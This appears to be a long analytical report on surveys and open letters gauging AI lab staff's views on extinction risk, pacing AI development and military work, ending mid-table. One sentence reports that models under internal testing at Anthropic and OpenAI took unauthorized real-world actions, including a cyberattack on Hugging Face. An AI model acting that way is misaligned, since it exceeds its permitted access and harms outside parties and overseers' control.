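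Hubinger's forecast is gloomier than the low end of Amodei's range, though both include the number 10. Hubinger gives more than a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, while Amodei's range is for a civilization-scale catastrophe at any time. Extinction within ten years is one such catastrophe, so anyone who gives it more than 10 percent must give the broader event at least as much.

Nolan made this kind of comparison when she described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10 percent median that AI Impacts found in 2022 for humans losing control of AI. That question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, so an AI researcher who answered 10 percent could have been thinking of the next two centuries and of outcomes in which people survive.

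Coxon and Marks gave no numbers, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can sincerely agree that AI "could" kill everyone. Both are well placed to know what their colleagues believe, but they were reporting impressions rather than survey results. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while Anthropic staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. If he is right, his sentence about what "the people building AI" believe fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

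Other insiders have made conditional predictions. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Turning this into a p(doom) would require knowing how likely he thinks companies are to build superintelligence that way.

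### Whether lab insiders know more

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers supported the September warning and the Pentagon rejected it. How seriously to take the warning depends largely on whether people inside the labs know something that others don't.

Frontier lab staff see new models before the public does. VandeHei and Allen argue that it would be reckless to dismiss people with this access, and say that the dozens of insiders they have talked to over several months have sounded increasingly frightened. That week OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers,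 and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for themselves, which could leave outsiders further behind.

Insiders have also seen skeptics' predictions fail. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember both what AI could do two and four years earlier and the arguments that progress would stop.

This knowledge is most useful for judging what AI will soon be able to do. Whether AI kills everyone also depends on governments, rival companies and how well defenses work, and training models gives a researcher no special insight into those. An alignment researcher does know how well current safety methods work, so Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his percentage estimate.

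Several selection effects also shaped who spoke out. Some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier labs. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, which probably attracts worried applicants, and Hubinger and Marks chose to work on safety there. Finally, all three chose to post. Colleagues who put the risk at 1 percent had little reason to join in, and those who put it at 60 percent may have kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Lab staff also discuss the subject constantly, so the three people who agreed did not form their judgments independently.

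Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to invite regulation that would favor them. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had quit and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. It also doesn't easily explain why a company's head of alignment science would say that the company is not clearly on track to solve the problem. But commercial pressure can shape what a company encourages its staff to believe even if no one is lying, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

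A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities avoid the subject because they fear losing funding. If so, social pressure may make the 5 percent median, which comes mostly from academics, somewhat too low, just as it may make the labs' figures too high. An anonymous questionnaire makes it easier for people to say what they think, but it doesn't reduce the effect of social pressure on their opinions.

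The only numerical comparison between OpenAI staff and safety researchers elsewhere comes from Bensinger's survey, and it doesn't suggest that inside knowledge made people more worried. The OpenAI respondents' median on the second question was 26 percent, the same as for everyone outside MIRI who named an employer, and their mean was lower, at 21 percent compared with 28. There were at most 22 OpenAI respondents, and probably far fewer. The answers also date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when insiders had less to be alarmed about.

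A lab could settle much of this by asking all new employees to estimate the risk when they join and again a year later, using the same outcome and deadline both times. If their estimates are already high when they join, selection explains most of the difference between labs and universities. If recruiters and sales engineers start with low estimates that rise after they see unreleased models, outsiders should give more weight to what insiders say.

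## Open letters as evidence of what lab staff think

With no staff survey available, journalists and campaigners often treat signatures on open letters as a measure of opinion inside the labs. The letter with the most signatures is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of rival AI companies published on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison described it in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

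### What the signers asked for

The signers warn that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They add that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

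Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause." The signers wanted a pause to be possible later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

The mild wording helped attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and that they didn't have to accept any particular view of the dangers. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when a signer meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a word like "stop" would have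 lost the organizers many signatures. He is probably right about that, but the ambiguity also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

### Counting the signers

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories" on July 30, but the organizers do not appear to have explained publicly how they checked signatories' employment. They did know who was behind at least one pseudonym, since an OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organizers preferred to list him as roon.

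*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list saved on July 28, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Outsiders can look up where a named researcher works, but they have to trust the organizers about the anonymous ones. The list is slightly broader than its description as "employees of frontier AI companies," since it includes a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

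Anthropic employees made up 47 percent of the signers, OpenAI employees 29 percent, Google employees 17 percent and Meta employees 5 percent. The AI researcher Andrew Trask took headcounts from LinkedIn on the same day to work out what share of each company's staff had signed. The table applies his headcounts to the saved list. The last column shows how the shares would change if the headcounts were off by 20 percent in either direction, which is possible because some people keep an old job on their profile and others have no profile.

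| Employer | Signers, July 28 | Headcount | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | 8.0–12.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | 2.6–3.9% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% | 0.1–2.3% |

The range for Google is so wide because the list mostly doesn't separate Google DeepMind from the rest of the company. At least one signer worked in Google's cloud business. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), and the 191 signers are 0.1 percent of that number. Trask did not calculate a share for Meta, whose 62 signers included a network engineer and a content producer as well as AI researchers.

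The shares Trask calculated were almost the same (9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent). He counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, which may also have picked up a few mentions in the comments. Later signatures could not have changed the shares much, since Anthropic's would have been 13 percent even if all 190 people who signed between July 28 and August 2 had worked there.

### A floor, and a low one

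About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, so at least that share agreed with the one sentence they signed. As with the 2018 Google petition, the others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the text. The count would be the same whether 10 percent of staff agreed and all of them signed, or 95 percent agreed and about one in ten of them signed. Answers from 100 randomly chosen employees would narrow that range far more than the 533 signatures do.

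The signatures are good evidence that support existed in several rival companies at once, which outsiders could not have taken for granted. Commentators read more into the list. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that it showed "such strong consensus," but by Trask's figures the signers were about 4 percent of the three labs' combined staff, too few to establish a consensus. Mowshowitz wrote that many lab employees were "terrified," but people could have signed without being terrified.

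The list is much more informative about leaders, because frontier labs have so few chief scientists that readers can check for each by name. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta all signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 percent of the best-known names signed. If so, the overall share combines a group the organizers pursued with a much larger one they may barely have reached.

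He also noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing, though the list can't show why.

### When the boss signs too

Signatures can overstate how strongly signers hold a view, as well as understate how many people share it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism the month before. An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's chief executive, several of its founders and its published policy.

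Some people in that position may sign because a respected colleague asked, or because they want their managers to see their name. Most signers probably meant what they signed, but a signature doesn't show whether the signer did. The official endorsements can't explain most of the total, since 86 percent of those who had signed by August 2 did so on or before the first day. But seeing a famous colleague's name, or knowing that the company was helping with the text, could have influenced people earlier.

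The request also required little of the labs in the short term, because it was addressed to the government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who objected that the leaders who signed ran these companies and "could just stop." The signers answer this in the statement, where they argue that a company that stops alone loses to its rivals. That is a reasonable argument, but it also means that signing didn't commit anyone to giving anything up.

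Meta engineers who signed were publicly at odds with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, though not with their chief scientist, who also signed. On the day the chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom." Far fewer people signed at Meta than at Anthropic, but each of Meta's 62 signatures is probably better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic.

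### One sentence, many reasons

Seventy signers, about 6 percent, had left public comments when akrolsmir saved the list. Commenters chose to write, so they may have stronger or more unusual views than the other signers. Even so, their reasons vary too much for the signatures to represent a single opinion about risk.

Some lab staff wanted AI development to slow down soon. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal."

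Others were not convinced that slowing down would ever be wise. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that slowing down should mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. These people might have answered a yes-or-no question about a slowdown differently from Clyde.

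They also disagreed about what the tools should be for. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced, while a Google engineer wanted to work with China. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding regulation, citing harm to labor markets and the environment among her reasons. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted because he distrusted governments with technology this powerful. A machine learning engineer at Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

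A few people signed mainly to influence what others believed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at the labs, and in China and the United States, saw that everyone else wanted to slow down too. Someone who wants to send colleagues that message has a good reason to sign even a text they find too weak.

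The list can't replace personal risk estimates either. Evan Hubinger, who later put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, signed the same text as Hadfield. Jacob Coxon signed it in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September, and his entry looks the same as those of colleagues who stayed.

### A letter on military work

Five months earlier, staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The signers urged the leaders of their own companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight," as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They argued that the government was trying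 to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

On February 27, 2026, Lee reported 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI. About a day later, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* listed 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. WrittenlyHub is not a strong source, but Engadget reported a similar split, with almost 400 Google employees among more than 450 signers. By March 10 the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

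The 573 Google signers were 0.3 percent of the company's employees. If all of them worked at DeepMind, they would be 5.6 percent of its July headcount. OpenAI's 93 signers were 0.9 percent of its July headcount, or 1.8 percent if the company was half that size in February. These shares may be slightly too high because former employees could also sign.

The share of staff who signed an open letter is almost certainly far below the share who agreed with it. In Zhang's 2019 survey, 74 percent of AI researchers opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. If opposition were only half as common at DeepMind, about 3,800 people there would oppose such work, more than six times the number of signers in all of Google.

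| | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the employer counts | About February 28, 2026 | July 28, 2026 |
| Google signers | 573 | 191 |
| OpenAI signers | 93 | 330 |
| Signers who withheld their names | About half | 24% |
| Who was asked to act | The signers' employers | The US government |

Three times as many Google staff signed the military letter as signed the pacing statement, while more than three times as many OpenAI staff signed the pacing statement as signed the military letter. Read as a survey, this would mean that Google staff care more about weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI staff more about runaway AI research. That may be partly true, given Google's history of protest since the 2018 petition over Project Maven. But the companies' positions could also explain the difference. OpenAI helped write and endorsed the pacing statement, and it signed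 its own military agreement at about the time the earlier military letter was collecting signatures.

The letter asked leaders to "continue to refuse," so OpenAI employees who signed before that agreement could see themselves as supporting their company's position. Afterward, signing could look like criticism of a decision management had already made.

The share of signers who stayed anonymous gives a rough idea of how risky signing felt. About half of the military letter's signers had withheld their names when Engadget reported on it, twice the share for the pacing statement. Among the pacing statement's signers, about a third of those at Google were anonymous, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and fewer than a fifth at OpenAI. Google was not among the companies that endorsed the statement in the first day, which may have made its staff more cautious. But an endorsement doesn't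 remove every reason for anonymity, since many Anthropic signers withheld their names even though their chief executive had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or future employers.

Letting people sign anonymously brings in those who agree but are afraid to be named, so the count gets closer to the true level of support. It also makes each signature weaker evidence of how much the signer would sacrifice. Staff who backed Anthropic in a court filing took a more formal step, signing in a personal capacity, according to Fortune. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees took the milder step of writing to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Adding up the names on all these documents would count some people twice and give equal weight to signatures that carried very different risks.

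Signature counts also depend on how easily a letter can circulate. A person familiar with the changes told Fortune (2026) in May that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests. A petition at Google today could therefore get fewer signatures because fewer employees see it, rather than because they are less concerned. Organizers could learn more from the next letter if they recorded how many employees opened it and let those who disagreed say so anonymously.

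## Differences by country, seniority and employer

Anthropic employees signed the July 2026 pacing statement at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind employees, but signatures can't show whether opinion differs that much between the two companies. Surveys can compare groups better if enough people in each group respond. Few surveys of AI workers meet that condition, so most of the differences they report by country or employer are uncertain, as are many of the similarities. Almost nobody has studied how opinion varies with seniority.

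### Where researchers took their first degree

The best evidence on differences by country comes from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who grouped researchers by where they had been undergraduates. They describe attitudes to military work as broadly consistent across groups. Each group generally opposed work on autonomous weapons most and military logistics least.

| First degree | Work on autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | Work on surveillance (−2 to 2) | Importance of managing US-China competition (0 to 3) |
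|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.89 | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| United States | −1.24 | −0.34 | 1.90 |
| Europe | −1.46 | −0.52 | 1.59 |

All three groups opposed weapons work, but researchers who had studied in China opposed it least and slightly favored surveillance work. Judging by how many people in each group answered other questions, about 30 to 40 of these researchers rated each military use. The margin of error for the difference between their ratings and another group's would then be roughly 0.45 points on weapons and 0.55 on surveillance.

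By that standard, the gaps between China-educated and Europe-educated researchers are probably real. The gap between China-educated and US-educated researchers is borderline on surveillance and could easily be chance on weapons. "Broadly consistent" fairly describes how researchers ranked the three uses, but it leaves out a likely difference in how strongly they objected.

The last column is much weaker evidence. Each respondent saw only five of the 13 issues, so the Chinese average comes from 17 people, the American one from 39 and the European one from 42, according to tables published with Zhang and colleagues' preprint. The difference between the Chinese and American averages was not statistically significant. If three of the 17 had answered 0 instead of 3, the Chinese average would have dropped to 1.73, below the American one.

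A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California may have more to lose from the rivalry than a colleague from Munich, for example if it makes visas harder to get. That could explain a higher rating, but the survey included no question about reasons.

Trust in institutions varied more clearly. US-educated researchers trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and three Chinese technology companies (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) significantly less than China-educated researchers did. The China-educated group also trusted Western technology companies more than the US-educated group did, and distinguished less between Chinese and Western companies.

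Some of this may reflect a general willingness to rate companies highly rather than views about either country. People from different countries can use the same rating scale differently, and a survey that asks each person only once can't distinguish that from a difference in views.

Zhang's team found no significant difference in support for Google's withdrawal from Project Maven by place of study or place of work after controlling for views on weapons, but the survey could have missed a large difference. Researchers working in Europe supported the withdrawal an estimated 0.74 points more on a five-point scale than those working in Asia, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

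There was a clearer regional gap on a question about openness, which bears on risk because anyone who has a trained model can use it without the developer's oversight. Researchers with a first degree from Asia averaged 4.04, meaning that their colleagues would need a very strong reason not to share trained models. Those with a first degree from North America averaged 3.16, close to the score for only encouraging sharing. The groups had 45 and 34 people, respectively. The gap is too large for chance to explain easily, although a survey that compares many groups on many questions will produce a few such gaps by chance.

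### Why place of study is a poor stand-in for China

Very few of the 2019 respondents did research in China. The survey asked about the US and Chinese militaries only if the respondent worked in one of those countries. About ten of the answers came from people outside the United States, and Zhang and colleagues left those answers out of their main comparison.

Most of the China-educated researchers had therefore moved abroad. They may have differed from classmates who stayed. Some may have left partly because they disliked something about working in China, while others simply got a place in a good doctoral program. They had also since spent years among foreign colleagues.

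On the military questions, a Tsinghua University graduate who had moved to California was judging surveillance work for American intelligence agencies, not Chinese ones. So the 0.21 in the table doesn't show that Chinese researchers support surveillance by the Chinese state. An immigrant might also be more careful than a citizen about criticizing the host country's security agencies, even in a confidential survey.

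The milder opposition to weapons is consistent with the nine-country public survey of January 2026, in which people in China distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses than Europeans did. But the public is a different population, and two surveys with similar results don't replace the missing survey of AI researchers working in China.

Part of that survey may already exist. In 2024, about 300 of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues said they worked in China, 8 percent of those who gave a location. A group of that size would give percentages accurate to within about 6 points, far more precise than anything available from 2019. The team didn't report this group's answers separately in its 2026 paper. Because the team was comparing researchers with the British public, it checked only whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest, and found no substantial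 differences. The questionnaire was available only in English, which probably put off some researchers in China, and those who replied may be unusually connected to the West.

### Students and scholars inside China

The most detailed survey done inside China covers students at two elite universities rather than AI researchers. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, reports answers collected in April 2024 from 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Corvino and Li recruited them through "Treehole" message boards that only current students can use, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan (up to about $2.80).

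Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite, between 51 and 61 percent of adults supported a pause.

Despite their optimism, 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. These figures come from the body of the article. Its opening summary gives them as 31 percent and 7 percent, apparently because the digits before the decimal point were dropped from 85.31 and 60.7.

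Seventeen percent of the Chinese students agreed that AI could pose a threat of human extinction, and 64 percent disagreed. They also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI lowest when the research institute Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question earlier, so the low ranking does not appear to be distinctively Chinese.

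The students took existential risk from AI more seriously when they compared it only with AI's other risks. It received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy, which 27 percent put first. A student can think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still think extinction is the worst thing AI might do.

The survey's main limit is that it covers students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They are not typical of young people in China, and most of them will never build an AI system. Even within this group, familiarity with AI may affect views. Tsinghua students said they knew more about AI than Peking University students did, and they were less likely to believe it would surpass human intelligence.

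Corvino and Li also warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are expected. The survey was anonymous, but students had to supply a WeChat ID to get paid, and a nervous student might have doubted that the ID would be kept separate from the answers. The questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most political, and the majority agreed with the government on both. Fear can't be the whole explanation for the students' support for regulation, because between 55 and 82 percent of Americans also supported it in differently worded polls.

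Another Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a research organization in Beijing, asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI." Corvino and Li report that 76 percent thought it could be achieved, though most did not expect it before 2050. The Chinese term covers everything from human-level AI to superintelligence, so respondents may have been estimating dates for different levels of AI.

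The same center asked a Chinese sample about pausing "giant AI experiments." Twenty-seven percent supported a pause of at least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted a pause for all research on large models. The total, about a third, is close to the share among the elite students. Ninety-one percent supported making an ethics and safety framework mandatory for large models used in social services.

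The reported results suggest that educated people in China are optimistic about AI and also support regulating it. None of the results concerns military work, so they don't show whether a Chinese engineer would refuse to build a weapon.

### Company size and coast

Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes to Pentagon work by coast or company size. They counted New York, Boston and Washington as East and San Francisco, Seattle and Los Angeles as West, and divided companies at 10,000 employees.

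Only 140 people answered the main question, which is too few to establish that these groups agree. If they were spread across the cities like the full sample, about 63 worked in the East and 77 in the West. If 19 percent of all AI professionals in the eastern cities and 29 percent in the western ones disliked Pentagon work, the difference would be large enough to matter to a recruiter, but a survey this small would miss it about seven times in ten. It would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more.

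The categories could also hide differences. Washington, D.C., where many companies depend on government contracts, is grouped with New York, where many AI professionals work in finance or advertising. A startup with 20 employees is in the same category as a company with 9,000. So the result is good evidence against a huge split between the coasts, such as half of one group and a tenth of the other disliking the work, but no evidence against a moderate one.

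Aiken's team also found that US citizens were slightly more likely to be positive and non-citizens to be neutral, but there were too few non-citizens to be confident of this. People in professional services, such as consulting, seemed more positive than researchers, engineers and analysts, as did people whose jobs didn't involve AI research and development. These differences are hints at most, but if they held up, they would mean that the people the Pentagon most wants to recruit are less keen to work for it than the other respondents.

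The type of customer a company serves may matter more to its workers' views than its size or location, as in the difference RAND found between Silicon Valley and defense contractors.

### Firms and universities

The London survey is much better for comparing workplaces. About 77 percent of its 4,260 respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The results of Field's small survey pointed in the same direction.

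People may come to see less danger in a technology when their salary depends on it, or people who already see less danger may be more willing to join a firm. Employees may also know from experience that some of the public's fears are misplaced. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers in firms were, however, more likely than those in universities to name hype (7 percent versus 4 percent) or jobs (9 percent versus 7 percent) as their greatest worry. Someone who works on a product sees how far it falls short of the advertising and may also see whose work it replaces. Hardly anyone in a firm named the environment, compared with 2 percent in universities.

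The difference on hype is probably real, but the one on jobs is doubtful, because with at most about 850 answers from outside universities, chance could produce a two-point gap. All these differences are small in practice, since more than nine in ten researchers in each sector named something other than hype.

Academic and industry researchers hardly differed on several other questions. Similar shares thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. They were also similarly concerned about AI's effects on different groups in society. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers wanted companies to get a creator's explicit permission before training models on their work, a rule that would be very expensive for some of the industry researchers' employers.

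These similarities deserve more weight than CSET's because a real difference of ten points would almost certainly have shown up in samples this large. In 2019, academics and industry researchers also gave nearly the same average answer on autonomous weapons. Whether someone works at a university or a company therefore seems to predict little about their opinions, at least among people who publish.

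### Seniority is largely untested

Researchers have collected several indicators of seniority but have seldom used them to compare attitudes. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for their ages and main activities, which could include management. They found no significant difference in attitudes by main activity and published no breakdown by age. Fewer than 20 respondents were over 55, too few for a useful age breakdown.

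Zhang and colleagues collected citation counts and the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written, but used them only to check for response bias. Senior researchers were underrepresented, so if their views differ from those of doctoral students, the overall results lean toward the students' views.

In the London survey, 71 percent of respondents had a doctorate. O'Donovan's team tested whether researchers' worries varied with gender, sector and three sets of opinions, but did not test career stage.

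Three other pieces of evidence weakly suggest that senior people are, if anything, more concerned: the British managers who had quit over harmful decisions, Samuel Marks's impression of his colleagues at Anthropic, and the well-known signatories of the July 2026 statement. But each has another possible explanation.

The gap matters because surveys count every respondent equally, while senior staff have more influence over what a company does. A chief scientist who objects to a contract may be able to stop it, but a new engineer can usually only ask to work on something else. Among the AI professionals Aiken's team surveyed, 46 percent thought their input mattered to company decisions about funding and 35 percent did not. If the 35 percent are mostly junior staff, their opinions may predict transfer requests but not which contracts the company accepts.

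Senior staff also tend to own more of the company. Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn over several years, and someone who resigns early loses the unearned ones. That can make a senior employee slower to object. But one who has already sold shares worth millions can more easily afford to leave than a junior colleague with rent to pay. To find out which effect is stronger, a survey would have to ask about unearned shares and savings as well as rank.

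Zhang's team could make a first comparison of senior and junior researchers' views on weapons without a new survey. It already has the respondents' citation records and their answers, and could publish averages for each group without identifying anyone.

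## What can go wrong when AI workers are surveyed

Small groups are one source of error in these surveys, but often not the largest. People who don't reply can distort a result more. Sponsors and respondents' worries about who will read their answers may also influence what respondents say. Researchers can roughly estimate the size of most of these errors, which helps show which findings would hold up despite them.

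### One survey, several response rates

CSET has published two response rates for the same survey. In 2020, Aiken and colleagues reported 160 responses and a rate of 4 percent. In its later comparison with RAND's study, CSET reported 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent. These figures imply that the number of people counted as invited grew from about 4,000 to about 11,700 (164 / 0.014). CSET did not explain the change. The later rate may have been based on emails sent instead of people invited, since three emails to each of 4,000 people would make 12,000, but this is a guess.

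The UCL survey also has several possible response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the questionnaire, 5,318 (5.3 percent) finished it and 4,260 (4.3 percent) were included in the analysis. The team published the 7.6 percent figure, while Grace used 4 percent when she criticized the survey. Both figures are correct, but only Grace's is limited to the people whose answers are in the results.

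| Survey | People invited | Published rate | Counted another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020 | About 4,000 | 4%, including partial answers | 3%, complete answers only |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3,030 | 17%, answered at least part | About 14%, answered the military questions |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% of those reached | 13% of all names on the list |
| UCL, 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6%, started | 4.3%, analyzed |
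| RAND, 2020–21 | About 107,000, implied by the rate | 1.1% | Not available |

RAND's response rate is the hardest to interpret because Ryseff planned to recruit partly through advertisements, and nobody knows how many engineers noticed an advertisement and ignored it. With an email list, researchers can at least count the invitations they sent.

Even respected surveys can have very low response rates when every stage is counted. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 5,410 of 5,961 members of a public panel, or 91 percent, answered a survey about AI in August 2024. The rate was 3 percent after allowing for people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. CSET's 4 percent looks less alarming by comparison, but Pew recruits from the whole adult population and can check its panel against census figures for age and education. CSET could not do this because nobody had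 authoritative figures for the age or citizenship of AI professionals.

### What the people who didn't answer could change

Miller and Aharoni (2015) point out in *Understanding Low Survey Response Rates Among Young U.S. Military Personnel* that nobody has established a minimum response rate that keeps bias low. According to RAND's full report on that work, nonrespondents include people who never knew about the survey or couldn't open it, as well as those who refused. An invitation lost in a spam folder causes bias only if the filtering is related to people's opinions.

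The size of the bias depends on how much more likely people with one view are to answer than everyone else. Suppose a share *s* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. The true share is then:

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

In CSET's survey, 24 percent of respondents felt negative about working on Pentagon projects. If people who felt this way were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, their true share would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 2 × 0.76), or about 14 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be about 39 percent. Neither case requires a large difference in behavior. With an overall response rate of 4 percent, the first case would mean that 7 percent of people who felt negative answered, compared with 3.5 percent of everyone else.

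| Result | As reported | If these people were twice as likely to answer | If half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: negative about Pentagon work | 24% | 14% | 39% |
| RAND: uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised | 71% | 55% | 83% |
| Zhang: oppose work on autonomous weapons | 74% | 59% | 85% |
| Zhang: would resign or threaten to over such work | 31% | 18% | 47% |

Majorities against autonomous weapons would therefore remain majorities even if one side had been twice as likely as the other to respond. CSET's finding that opponents of Pentagon work are a minority would also hold. For half of AI professionals to feel negative about the work, those who did would have had to respond at less than a third of the rate of everyone else. But the survey can't establish whether the minority is one in seven or two in five, which an employer staffing a defense project would want to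 know.

The survey data show almost nothing about how many people feel negative unless we make an assumption about who answers. About 33 of the 4,000 people invited told CSET that they felt negative. If everyone who skipped the question or the survey felt positive or neutral, the true share would be about 1 percent. If they all felt negative, it would be about 97 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can rule them out only by judgment.

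### What the checks can rule out

To test whether the survey's subject was putting people off, Aiken's team at CSET ran three pilot rounds with 300 people each. The invitations named either Georgetown University or CSET as the sponsor, and described the research as being about either national security or the AI workforce. Some also included short biographies of the researchers. Response rates ranged from 3 to 6 percent.

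This test was too small to detect much. Even with 300 people receiving each version, a doubling of the response rate from 3 to 6 percent would mean 18 replies instead of nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two versions can also get similar response rates from different kinds of people. If the word "defense" attracted five supporters of the military and put off five opponents, the response rate would stay the same but the results would change. The team could have detected this only by comparing the answers from each version, and about a dozen replies per round were too few for a useful comparison.

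The check on the 2019 survey of AI researchers was better. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents, and their figures imply that academics made up about 70 percent of those invited but 80 percent of those who responded. If academics were 10 percentage points more opposed to autonomous weapons than other researchers, correcting the imbalance would lower overall opposition by only 1 point. The check therefore rules out a large error from having too many academics, but not one from having too many opponents of the military among them.

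Few people can have abandoned the 2023 AI Impacts survey because they disliked its disputed questions about extinction, although some may have guessed the subject and never opened it. AI Impacts reports that about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that 95 percent of those who answered at least one reached the end. Overall, roughly four in five people who looked at the survey finished it, compared with 70 percent of those who started the UCL survey. AI Impacts paid its respondents and UCL didn't, which may explain the difference.

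### How little 19 people can show

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a survey many times with new random samples, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than the usual "plus or minus" formula.

| Result | People | Share | 95% interval |
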